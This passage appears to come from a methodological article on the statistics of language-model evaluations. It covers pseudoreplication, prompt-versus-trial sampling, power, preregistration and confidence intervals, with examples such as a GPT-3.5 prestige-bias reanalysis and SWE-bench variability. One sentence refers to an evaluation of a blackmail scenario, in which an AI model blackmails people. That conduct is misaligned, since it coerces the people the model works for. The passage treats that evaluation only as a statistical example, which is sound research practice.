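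In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, the ecologist Hurlbert (1984) found the same fault in field studies. In one example, a researcher tests whether maple leaves on a lake bed rot at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres. The researcher uses eight bags of leaves at each depth, but puts all eight in a single spot. Hurlbert writes that a significance test is still legitimate, but a significant result is evidence only of a difference between the two spots. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Presenting the result as a difference between depths is what Hurlbert called pseudoreplication.

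Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments and the places on the lake bed as the experimental units, which the researcher needs more of. In a model evaluation, prompts correspond to the places and trials to the bags. Anthropic's comparison of one blackmail scenario with one control version is like sampling the lake at one spot per depth, and its tiny p-value has the same limitation. The 40-prompt example is less severe because it has enough units for a valid test, but pooling the trials discards the information about how the units differ. Hurlbert calls this sacrificial pseudoreplication.

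The error was common. Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics (methods such as significance tests).

Nearly three decades later, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) described the problem as pervasive but largely ignored. For example, psychologists who measure unconscious attitudes show participants photographs of Black and white people, chosen from many possible photographs, but their analyses seldom account for that choice. A significant result may then fail to recur when another team uses different photographs of the same kind, even if that team tests thousands of participants. The paper recommends a mixed model, which estimates the variation between participants and between photographs at the same time.

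Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies these ideas to language models by distinguishing three units that researchers tend to confuse. The unit of observation is a single answer. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. If a study gives each of four models the same prompt 20 times and draws a conclusion about language models in general, it has 80 observations but only four experimental units. With fewer than five models, Lin advises treating the comparison as a description of those models. GYROval warns that even in panels of 11 to 20 models, common tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have a real rate of 8% to 12%.

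### A bias study that lost its significant result

In a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, von Wedel and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, favours prestigious universities when it reviews research. They asked the model to accept or reject 30 medical abstracts, pairing each abstract with the same 30 university affiliations, one at a time. Ten affiliations came from each of three tiers of prestige. They ran each of the 900 combinations 250 times, which produced 225,000 decisions.

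GPT-3.5 accepted 38.4% of the abstracts with top-tier affiliations, 37.5% with middle-tier ones and 36.7% with low-tier ones. The team compared these proportions using a test that treated the 225,000 decisions as independent, and found a small but highly significant bias.

Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, reanalysed the data in two ways. One analysis, much like the original, assumed independence. The other used a random-effects model, which assumes that some abstracts and some universities are more acceptable to GPT-3.5 than others, and estimates how large those differences are. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are acceptances divided by rejections and a ratio of 1 means no difference from the middle tier.

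| Compared with the middle tier | Assuming independence | Random-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier, odds ratio (95% interval) | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06) | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22) |
| Top tier, p | below 0.001 | 0.27 |
| Low tier, odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07) |
| Low tier, p | 0.002 | 0.36 |

Both ratios are slightly further from 1 in the random-effects model, so the estimated bias is slightly larger, but the intervals are so much wider that neither ratio differs significantly from 1.

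The intraclass correlation was 0.69, so with 250 repeats the design effect is about 173. Gallo and colleagues calculated that the 250 answers to each combination carried as much information as 1.45 independent answers. Ten repeats would have carried as much as 1.39. In a second dataset, from a study of medical diagnosis, the repeats used five different prompting strategies. The correlation was still 0.73, so varying the instructions for the same case did not make the answers close to independent.

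The figure of 1.45 probably makes the comparison between tiers look weaker than it was. A design effect of 173 should widen an interval about 13-fold, but the interval for the top tier became only about seven times as wide, probably because every abstract appeared with every university. If GPT-3.5 accepts one abstract unusually often, that raises the acceptance rates of all three tiers and cancels out when they are compared. Differences between universities remain, and there were only ten per tier. Gallo and colleagues suggest that better planning would have led the original team to include more abstracts. For this comparison, more universities might have helped at least as much.

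In a published reply to the criticism, the original team suggested that the responses might count as independent samples because the model is complex and its output is random. Gallo and colleagues compare this to asking one person the same survey question 250 times, with no memory of the earlier answers, and counting the answers as 250 people. The reply is correct in one sense, because once an evaluator has fixed the prompt, each trial is a new random draw that does not affect the next. The trials are correlated only when the evaluator treats the prompts as a sample from a wider set, since all the trials on one prompt then share whatever is peculiar to it. A claim about how GPT-3.5 treats prestigious universities in general requires treating the prompts as such a sample.

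The reanalysis does not rule out bias in GPT-3.5, because the interval for the top tier includes 22% higher odds of acceptance. Gallo and colleagues also calculated that a study of this size, analysed as they propose, would have only a 33% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points, compared with nearly 100% if the answers were independent. A later audit, *Prestige over merit* (2025), found a strong and consistent bias in language models' reviews of papers. Identical papers had a significantly higher risk of rejection when they carried the name of a less prestigious institution.

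The same problem can go unnoticed in a large set of prompts if many of them derive from a few originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for example, produced 5,000 rewritten mathematics problems from only 100 originals. They reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the rewritten problems and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. They resampled the data 2,000 times to see how much the results varied, each time drawing whole families of problems (an original with all its versions) instead of single answers. The change in performance was significant in only 8 of the 20 models. In about half of those 8, it was no longer significant once the team allowed for the larger numbers in the rewritten problems.

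The other 12 models may still have a real weakness that 100 originals are too few to reveal. A drop in many models' scores does not make up for the small number of originals, because all the models attempted the same ones. If the rewriting happened to make a few of those originals harder, it could lower every model's score.

### Where the criticism does not apply

According to the 2012 blog post, analysing prompts as fixed "is not always an error". The cycle test has the right standard error for a claim about a fixed set, such as the published driving-theory questions.

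Repeats are also essential when the claim is about a single prompt. For example, a hospital may want to know how often a model would change its diagnosis if a doctor submitted the same case twice. It can find out only by repeating the case, not by running a thousand different cases once each. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the opposite mistake to the one in the bias study. Researchers comparing prompt wordings often generate one answer per wording and attribute any difference to the wording, though two answers to the same wording might have differed just as much.

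The two tests also agree when an effect barely varies across prompts. If the true per-prompt differences in the doctor example had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 20, the standard errors would be 1.7 points over cycles and 1.8 over prompts, and both p-values would be about 0.002. Forster and Dickinson found that some of the corrected tests used in psychology are very conservative in such cases and can miss real effects. Averaging by prompt does not have this drawback here, so the evaluator loses almost nothing by using the prompt test and does not have to assume in advance that the effect is uniform. Checking that assumption would take a fair number of prompts, because a variance estimated from four or five is very uncertain.

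Careful matching does not remove the need for Clark's correction, although some psychologists have argued that it does. Pairing each noun with a verb of the same length and frequency makes a lucky choice of easy nouns much less likely. Evaluators can match even better by using the same prompts in both conditions, as in the doctor example, which removes differences in how readily the model agrees with each mistaken claim. But the mention of being a doctor still has a stronger effect on some prompts than on others, and the 20-point standard deviation in the example measures this remaining variation.

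The cycle test is valid for a general claim if every cycle uses new prompts. Suppose the evaluator had drawn 40 new mistaken claims for each of the 25 cycles, 1,000 in all, and had again found a difference of 6 points. A lucky choice of prompts in one cycle would not carry over to the next, so the spread of the cycle differences would include the variation between prompts. The standard error would be 1.8 points and p about 0.003, with the same number of answers, 2,000.

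## Choosing the number of prompts and trials

An evaluator can work out how precise an evaluation will be before running it. The evaluator names the smallest difference that matters, runs a small pilot to estimate the between-prompt and within-prompt variances, computes the interval each possible design would give, and then fixes the numbers of prompts and trials. Skipping these steps can leave even a large evaluation too imprecise. The doctor example used 40 prompts and 25 trials per condition, for 2,000 answers in total, yet the prompt test had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a true general effect of 6 points.

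### The smallest difference that matters

Choosing the smallest difference worth detecting is a practical judgement, and the evaluator should make it before seeing any results. Suppose a developer would retrain the model only if mentioning a medical job raised agreement with mistaken claims by at least 6 percentage points. The evaluation then has to detect a 6-point difference reliably, but not a 1-point difference.

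The usual measure of reliability is power, the probability that a test gives a significant result when the true difference has a stated size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. With a significance threshold of 0.05, Miller's formula for the number of prompts becomes

N = 7.85 × (B + W/R)/δ²

where δ is the smallest difference that matters, and B and W are the variances of the differences between the two conditions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference has to lie another 0.84 beyond that, so that chance pulls the estimate back below the threshold in only 20% of evaluations.

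In the doctor example, B is 0.04 and W is 0.30. Detecting a 6-point difference takes about 740 prompts with one trial per condition, 415 with two, or 220 with five. Even with unlimited trials it takes 88 prompts, so the example's 40 prompts were too few regardless of the number of trials.

Because δ is squared, halving it quadruples the number of prompts needed. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 prompts if B is 1/9 and there is no within-prompt noise, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) does a similar calculation for methods that automatically improve AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The median margin between methods in nine papers was 3.4 points. Detecting a margin of that size takes 5 to 23 independent runs of each method, depending on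 the benchmark, and detecting a margin of 1.2 points takes 33 to 181.

If the claim is about a fixed set of prompts, the evaluator chooses only the number of cycles. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. An agent's score typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from one cycle to the next. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 cycles per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply only to improvements on those 500 tasks.

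### Estimating the two variances from a pilot

A pilot for the doctor example might put 40 prompts to the model three times in each condition, for 240 answers in all.

The within-prompt variance comes from disagreement between trials on the same prompt. If the model agrees with the mistaken claim in a share p of the R trials on a prompt, the estimate for that prompt is

R/(R − 1) × p(1 − p)

and the evaluator averages this over the prompts. The factor R/(R − 1) is needed because the trials lie closer to their own average than to the true expected score, which makes them look less variable than they are. With two trials per prompt, the result is simply half the share of prompts on which the two trials disagree. Suppose the pilot gives 0.15 in each condition. The variances add up when one score is subtracted from the other, so W is 0.30.

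For the between-prompt variance, the evaluator starts with the 40 per-prompt differences. Suppose their variance is 0.14. This is larger than B, because each difference is based on only three trials per condition and still contains noise with a variance of W/R. That noise has to be subtracted:

B = 0.14 − 0.30/3 = 0.04

An evaluator who forgot the subtraction would estimate the between-prompt standard deviation of the effect as 37 points instead of 20. For a design with five trials per condition, the formula would then give twice as many prompts as necessary. In a small pilot, the subtraction can give a negative number. This means the between-prompt variance was too small for the pilot to measure, and planning as though it were zero would be rash.

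The pilot should not be used to choose δ. Its estimate of the effect has a standard error of about 6 points, so it can barely distinguish a true effect of 0 from one of 6 points.

The variance estimates are rough too. With 40 prompts, the estimate of B could easily be wrong by 0.03, so it is sensible to test the plan with a higher value. If B were 0.07, the standard error for 40 prompts with 25 trials would rise from 3.6 to 4.5 points. With 500 prompts and two trials, it would rise only from 1.9 to 2.1. Designs with many prompts are therefore safer when the pilot gives a poor estimate of B.

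*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked pilot predictions against real results. One test used mathematics problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had rewritten with new names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from only 10 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across draws, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. A pilot on 15 other original questions predicted that the 10-template design would be 3.49 times as variable as the 100-template design, and held-out data gave 3.52 (both medians over 20 ways of dividing the data). Individual predictions were off by up to 16%, and pilots with only six original questions often did much worse.

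That pilot took 2,560 answers, more than the 1,600 needed for the evaluation itself, so it would make sense only if the evaluator could reuse the estimates. Earlier results on the same benchmark require no new answers. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of three earlier systems predicted the variability of a typical new system's score with a median error of 1%. Results from studies of people are not a safe substitute. Lin warns that sample-size formulas can give far too optimistic results for language models, whose answers vary less than people's.

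### Dividing a budget of 1,000 trials

Suppose the evaluator can run at most 1,000 trials per condition in the doctor example. The last column shows the smallest true difference that each design would detect with 80% power.

| Prompts | Trials per prompt | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 3.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
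| 500 | 2 | 1.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.8 points | 5.2 points |

With T trials in total and R trials per prompt, there are T/R prompts, and the variance of the average difference is (R × B + W)/T. The within-prompt part, W/T, doesn't depend on how the evaluator divides the trials among prompts. The between-prompt part, R × B/T, grows with R because more trials per prompt mean fewer prompts. One trial per prompt is therefore the most precise design when adding prompts requires no extra resources.

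Running one trial per prompt cannot separate the two variances. If a model gets half of 1,000 prompts right, it may have an even chance on every prompt, or it may always solve 500 of them and never the rest. One trial per prompt cannot distinguish these cases. The evaluator can still compute a valid interval for the general score, but not the fixed-set interval or the intraclass correlation. With two trials per prompt, the evaluator can compute both, and the standard error in this example increases by only a tenth of a point. Repeating only a random subset of the prompts increases it even less.

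An evaluator who runs out of questions can vary the wording of the instructions instead of repeating the same prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its method therefore adds questions first and then varies the wording of the instructions, which roughly halved the error.

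*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for dividing a budget between new tasks and repeats. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6% for the same 1,100 answers. Giving extra trials to the prompts whose answers varied most in a pilot is riskier, because noise in a small pilot can make the results less precise than if every group had the same number of trials, according to a proof by Cai and Rafi cited in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026).

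### How much repetition helped on a coding benchmark

Zhou and colleagues measured what repeated trials can achieve on a real test, their set of recent LeetCode problems. They gave each of 16 models from five providers five trials per problem under each of two instruction templates, one detailed and one minimal. LeetCode's judge ran the code and accepted or rejected it. They dropped one of the original 100 problems because GPT-4.1 had returned no answers to it under one template, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 trials.

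Each model's score under one template rests on 495 trials. It is tempting to pool them as though they were independent, but the resulting interval is wrong for both targets. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% with the detailed template, and its 95% intervals had these widths:

| Interval | Width |
|---|---|
| All 495 trials pooled | 8.6 points |
| General score | 18.2 points |
| Fixed-set score | 4.1 points |

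For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the right width for new problems and twice the right width for these 99. It is too narrow for new problems because of the design effect, and too wide for the fixed set because the calculation counts lasting differences in difficulty between problems as chance. With the correct method for new problems, the team could not reliably separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

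One trial per problem gives a variance of (B + W)/N and unlimited trials give B/N, so repeating trials can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + W/B. In the study, the median of this maximum across models was 1.34, which means that unlimited trials would narrow the interval by 14%. The largest was 1.71, which would narrow the interval by 23%. An evaluator could narrow the median model's interval by the same 14% by adding 34 problems and running each problem once.

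Repeating trials helped so little because the models were consistent. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five trials or failed all five. In Miller's hypothetical example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems, unlimited trials would narrow the confidence interval by 42% compared with one trial per problem.

New problems are rarely free, however. Let c_p be the cost of a new prompt and c_t the cost of a trial. N prompts with R trials each then cost N(c_p + R × c_t), and the best design for a given budget is the one with the smallest value of

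(B + W/R) × (c_p + R × c_t)

A larger R shrinks the first factor and increases the second. The product is smallest at

R* = √((W/B) × (c_p/c_t))

On the LeetCode problems, W/B was about 0.28. At that ratio, repeating trials becomes worthwhile once adding a problem takes more resources than running about 3.5 trials, and five trials per problem is the best choice if adding one takes as many resources as 88 trials. A wrong guess about these resources does little harm. With five trials per problem, the interval would be only 1.3% wider than under the best design if a problem took ten times the resources assumed, and 9% wider if it took a tenth.

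In the doctor example, W/B is 7.5, much higher than on LeetCode, partly because comparing two conditions on the same prompts cancels out much of the difference in difficulty between prompts. Twenty-five trials per condition would be best if a new prompt cost as much as 83 pairs of trials, which is possible if a medical expert has to check each prompt. The formula helps divide a budget between prompts and trials, but it does not show whether the budget is large enough. With 25 trials per condition, the evaluator would still need about 114 prompts to detect a 6-point difference.

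Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat trials on their benchmark is to estimate the two variances. Two or three trials were enough for a rough estimate. When they used a pilot of that size on half the problems to estimate the ceiling for the other half, the average error was 0.18 to 0.27, which is large given that the typical ceiling is only 0.34 above 1.

The 23% ceiling comes from one set of Python problems at a temperature of 0.3, and it may be much higher on other tests. Many studies that sample repeatedly use temperatures between 0.6 and 1, where answers usually vary more. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have more variation between trials for repetition to average out. The team could not check whether the models' behaviour drifted over time, because each provider processed all the trials for a template in one batch and in an unknown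 order. The formulas apply to other tests, but an evaluator has to estimate B and W again for each one.

### Why lowering the temperature is not a shortcut

Setting the temperature to zero reduces within-prompt noise, but it can also change the expected score that the evaluator is trying to estimate. In the true/false example from the first section, the model's expected score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero. Miller advises against using this setting unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

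Setting the temperature to zero can reduce precision even when the average stays the same. In Miller's example, the prompts' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature zero, the expected score is still 50% and W is zero, but every prompt now scores 0 or 1, which triples B to 1/4. The variance that was within prompts is now between them, so more trials can no longer average it out. With 100 prompts and ten trials each, the standard error of the general score is 3.2 points at the original temperature and 5.0 points at zero.

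Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent using the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at zero. Its scores at temperature zero still varied from 18.2% to 21.4% over ten cycles. With another model, Devstral-2, the temperature made almost no difference to the average score, so an evaluator can't predict the size of the effect without testing for it.

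If the model answers in a single token, a better way to remove the noise from sampling answers is to use the probability that the model assigns to the correct token as the score. This probability is the expected score, so the evaluator doesn't need to sample any answers. In the example with evenly spread chances, this reduces the variance by two thirds, as much as unlimited trials would.

### Adding cycles until the result is significant

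Suppose the evaluator runs 25 cycles, finds p = 0.08, runs another 25, tests again, and continues until p falls below 0.05. A standard p-value is calculated as if the evaluator had fixed the number of trials in advance. Here, each test is another opportunity to get a significant result by chance, and the evaluator stops as soon as one appears.

If the mention of being a doctor has no average effect on these 40 prompts, a single cycle test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing after every batch of 25 cycles raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 14% within five batches, 19% within ten and 25% within twenty. With no limit on the number of batches, a false positive is eventually certain.

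The problem is worse for a general claim, because the cycle test's false-positive rate rises with the number of cycles even if the evaluator tests only once. The prompt test is less vulnerable, because cycles beyond the first 25 barely change its result. But adding new prompts in equal batches and testing after each batch inflates the prompt test's false-positive rate in the same way.

An evaluator who wants the option of stopping early can plan, for example, five equally spaced tests. Using a p-value threshold of about 0.016 for each test, instead of 0.05, keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%.

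Another option is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it contains zero. Lin's example is to sample until the 95% interval for a mean score on a five-point scale is no wider than ±0.2. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works this way, using credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% while changing the scores by an average of 0.6 points.

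The method requires the prompts to be in random order, since otherwise the evaluation might stop after a run of easy ones. The tool stops less readily when the score is below 1%, because stopping early could miss a rare success. Even a narrow interval may exclude the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

### Registering the plan

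Preregistration means depositing a dated plan, usually in a public registry, before collecting the data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, provide a template for experiments with language models, and Lin has a similar list. For the doctor example, a plan based on their advice could look like this:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
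| Claim | Average effect over a stated list of 2,000 mistaken medical claims |
| Prompts | 500 drawn at random from the list, with the exact wording of both conditions |
| Trials | Two per prompt and condition, 2,000 answers in all |
| Model | Exact version, temperature, other settings and dates |
| Grading | The grader, its instructions and a rule for unreadable answers |
| Main test | t-test on the 500 per-prompt differences, with a threshold of 0.05 |
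| Stopping | No further trials after the 2,000, whatever the result |
| Other analyses | Labelled as exploratory |

The evaluator should also state in the plan how they will correct for having several main tests, if there are several. If the prompts still need work, Lin suggests registering the plan for developing them first and the final experiment later. The pilot's answers should stay out of the main test, because the evaluator has already seen which result they favor.

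For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the team wrote a detailed plan, locking its predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and grading scripts in one file before generating any data. The team's software also stopped the experiment if a provider returned a model version other than the registered one.

Researchers can still depart from a registered plan, but readers can see where they did. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) dropped one agent from an experiment because the failure under study occurred in none of its 120 pilot episodes. The registered stopping rule called for this, but the paper still reported it as a deviation. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, includes a table that compares each registered analysis with what the team actually did. The table discloses that one analysis used pilot data the plan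 had excluded, and that one registered check was never run.

With language models, a dated plan gives less protection than in a study of people. The model is always available, so a researcher can try many prompts in private and register the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose running the registered experiment on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. Waiting for a new model doesn't help with a claim about one particular model. For that, the evaluator needs prompts that nobody has yet tried on it.

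## Putting a confidence interval on one score

Once the trials are graded, the evaluator has a table with one row per prompt and one column per cycle, and must turn it into a score with a confidence interval. The simplest method works well when the prompt set is large, the prompts are unrelated, and scores are well away from 0% and 100%. The more complicated methods are for data that don't meet one of these conditions.

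### The standard error over prompts

The evaluator first averages the trials on each prompt, which gives N numbers s_i with a mean of s. The standard error for the general score is

√( Σ(s_i − s)² / (N(N − 1)) )

and the 95% interval is s plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The evaluator does not need to estimate B and W separately, because the spread of the prompt averages already contains both.

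In the four-prompt run from the first section, the prompt averages were 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. The standard error is 21.5 points, and the interval runs from 8% to 92%. This is too narrow, because a standard error estimated from four numbers is very uncertain. Student's t distribution allows for that by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 3.18, which widens the interval to −18% to 118%. With 30 prompts the multiplier is 2.05, so the correction hardly matters.

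For the fixed-set score, only the variation within rows counts. If the trials are right or wrong, the standard error is

(1/N) × √( Σ s_i(1 − s_i)/(R − 1) )

which is 11.8 points in the same example.

A common mistake is to use √(s(1 − s)/N) as the standard error when scores can be fractions. Miller found this in the Llama 3 report, which applied the formula even to tests with partial credit. Fractional scores vary less than zeros and ones with the same average, so the formula makes the intervals too wide. The same problem arises when each prompt's score is an average over several trials. In the four-prompt run, the formula would give a standard error of 25 points instead of 21.5.

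The method assumes that the evaluator drew the prompts independently and drew enough of them for the average score to follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem guarantees the bell curve for very large samples, but not for a set of 20 or 50 prompts.

### Prompts that come in families

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, so the prompts are not independent. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for such data:

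(1/N) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s) )² )

Here s_ic is the score on prompt i in family c. The evaluator adds up each family's deviations from the overall mean, squares each family's total, and adds the squares. If the prompts in a family tend to score high or low together, their deviations add up before the squaring and the standard error grows. If each family is ten translations of a question that always get the same score, the standard error is √10 (about 3.2) times the plain one. If the translations' scores are unrelated, the two standard errors are about equal.

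Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains school mathematics problems in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Families | Plain standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | 1.88 |
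| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect. For DROP it is about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions carry as much information as about 1,000 unrelated ones. The adjustment is much smaller for RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, compared with 16 for DROP. Miller concludes that the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading comprehension were probably too narrow.

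Repeated trials of the same prompt also form a family. If the evaluator enters every trial separately and treats each prompt as a family, the clustered formula gives almost exactly the same standard error as a calculation from prompt averages. When prompts also share passages, each passage should be a family, because the evaluator drew the passages independently.

The formula for the clustered interval needs many groups of questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions and found that both the plain and clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should.

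### Resampling the data

The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation. The evaluator draws N prompts with replacement from the N in the table and averages their scores. Some prompts may be drawn more than once and others not at all. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the range covering the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval.

The meaning of the interval depends on what the evaluator resamples. For the general score, the evaluator should resample whole prompts and keep all their trials. For the fixed-set score, the evaluator should keep every prompt and resample only the trials within it. The second method needs a fair number of trials per prompt, because with only two, the simulated variance is half what it should be.

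Resampling prompts and then trials within each drawn prompt counts the trial noise twice, because the prompt averages already contain it. In Miller's example with evenly spread chances of success and two trials per prompt, this would make the standard error about 12% too large.

If the prompts come in families, the evaluator has to draw whole families. Qiu tested this on the rewritten mathematics problems by drawing 100 problems from varying numbers of templates and repeating the draw 1,000 times. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the score on the whole pool (their coverage).

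| Templates × versions | Plain interval | Bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

The bootstrap over templates is much better than the plain interval but still fails when there are few templates. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two of SWE-bench Verified's code repositories, a bootstrap over repositories had 53% coverage. With a single repository, coverage was zero because every resample contains the same repository, so the interval has no width.

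So few families provide too little data to estimate how much families differ, so Qiu took a measure of this, ρ, from a pilot or from earlier systems' results. Multiplying the plain standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of problems per family, brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated sets, including the single-repository one. The correction worked for the average success rate but not for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage with ten templates was still only 76%.

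For an ordinary average over many prompts, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary because the formula gives the same answer. The bootstrap also works for scores that have no simple formula, but on small sets it has the same weakness as the formula. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, every resample is also 20 out of 20, so the interval has zero width.

### The dispute over the normal approximation

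Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem. Bowyer and colleagues accept this for benchmarks with thousands of prompts but argue against it for sets of up to a few hundred. These smaller sets are increasingly common because specialist questions take a lot of work to write.

One simulation drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and generated 200 test results for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 prompts. At 100 prompts, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer prompts. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

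Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for right-or-wrong scores. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is

( s + z²/2N ± z√( s(1 − s)/N + z²/4N² ) ) / (1 + z²/N)

The normal interval uses the standard error computed at the observed score, and that standard error is zero when the model gets everything right. Wilson's interval instead contains every possible true score that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed at that true score. Solving this condition for the true score gives Wilson's formula.

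The other replacement is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true accuracy chosen before seeing the data. If the prior treats every accuracy as equally likely and the model gets k of N prompts right, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k). The middle 95% of this distribution is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies inside it. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. SciPy, a standard Python library, computes both replacements in a line or two.

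| Result | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 | 52.5% to 71.5% | 52.2% to 70.9% | 52.2% to 70.9% |
| 97 of 100 | 93.7% to 100.3% | 91.5% to 99.0% | 91.6% to 98.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The choice of method barely matters for a score of 62%, but it matters a good deal for one of 97%.

The simulation favors the Bayesian method somewhat, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. This guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-approximation intervals.

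Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, provides a check without this problem. One part simulated tests at 12 fixed success rates from 2% to 98%. The other drew small subsets from real benchmark results and took the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The coverage of the 95% intervals was:

| Prompts | Normal, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Normal, real results | Wilson, real results |
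|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% | 85% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The simulated figures are lower because seven of the 12 success rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, 74% of 15-prompt tests contain no successes, and the normal interval then has zero width. On real results, the normal interval was nearly right at 100 prompts. Bowyer and colleagues are therefore correct about small sets and extreme scores, but the normal interval is adequate for a few hundred prompts and a score near 60%. They decline to name a cutoff, and point out that their replacement intervals do no worse on large sets.

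Most of Miller's framework holds despite the criticism. The variance formula for the general score is valid for any number of prompts, because the law of total variance does not assume a normal distribution. The criticism concerns estimating that variance from a small set of prompts and multiplying its square root by 1.96. With the 1,000 or more questions that Miller recommends, the normal approximation is usually good.

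The Wilson formula requires independent prompts and one right-or-wrong result per prompt, so it can't be used with fractional averages. For fractional scores, Arawjo recommends computing a t-interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back, which keeps both ends between 0% and 100%. In simulations with 15 prompts and continuous scores, its coverage was 95%, compared with 88% for an ordinary t-interval. Arawjo has not yet reported how well the methods perform when each prompt has several trials.

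*Don't Pass@k* (2025) offers a Bayesian method for repeated trials, including trials with graded marks. It gives each question its own prior and combines the results into an interval with a simple formula. Because the questions stay the same, the interval applies to the score on that fixed set. Adding questions does not reduce the prior's effect. If a model answers every question correctly in all ten trials and each question has a uniform prior, the estimate is 11/12, or 92%, however many questions there are.

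### Mixed and hierarchical models

In its simplest form, a mixed model for right-or-wrong answers is

log-odds of a right answer on prompt i = a + b_i

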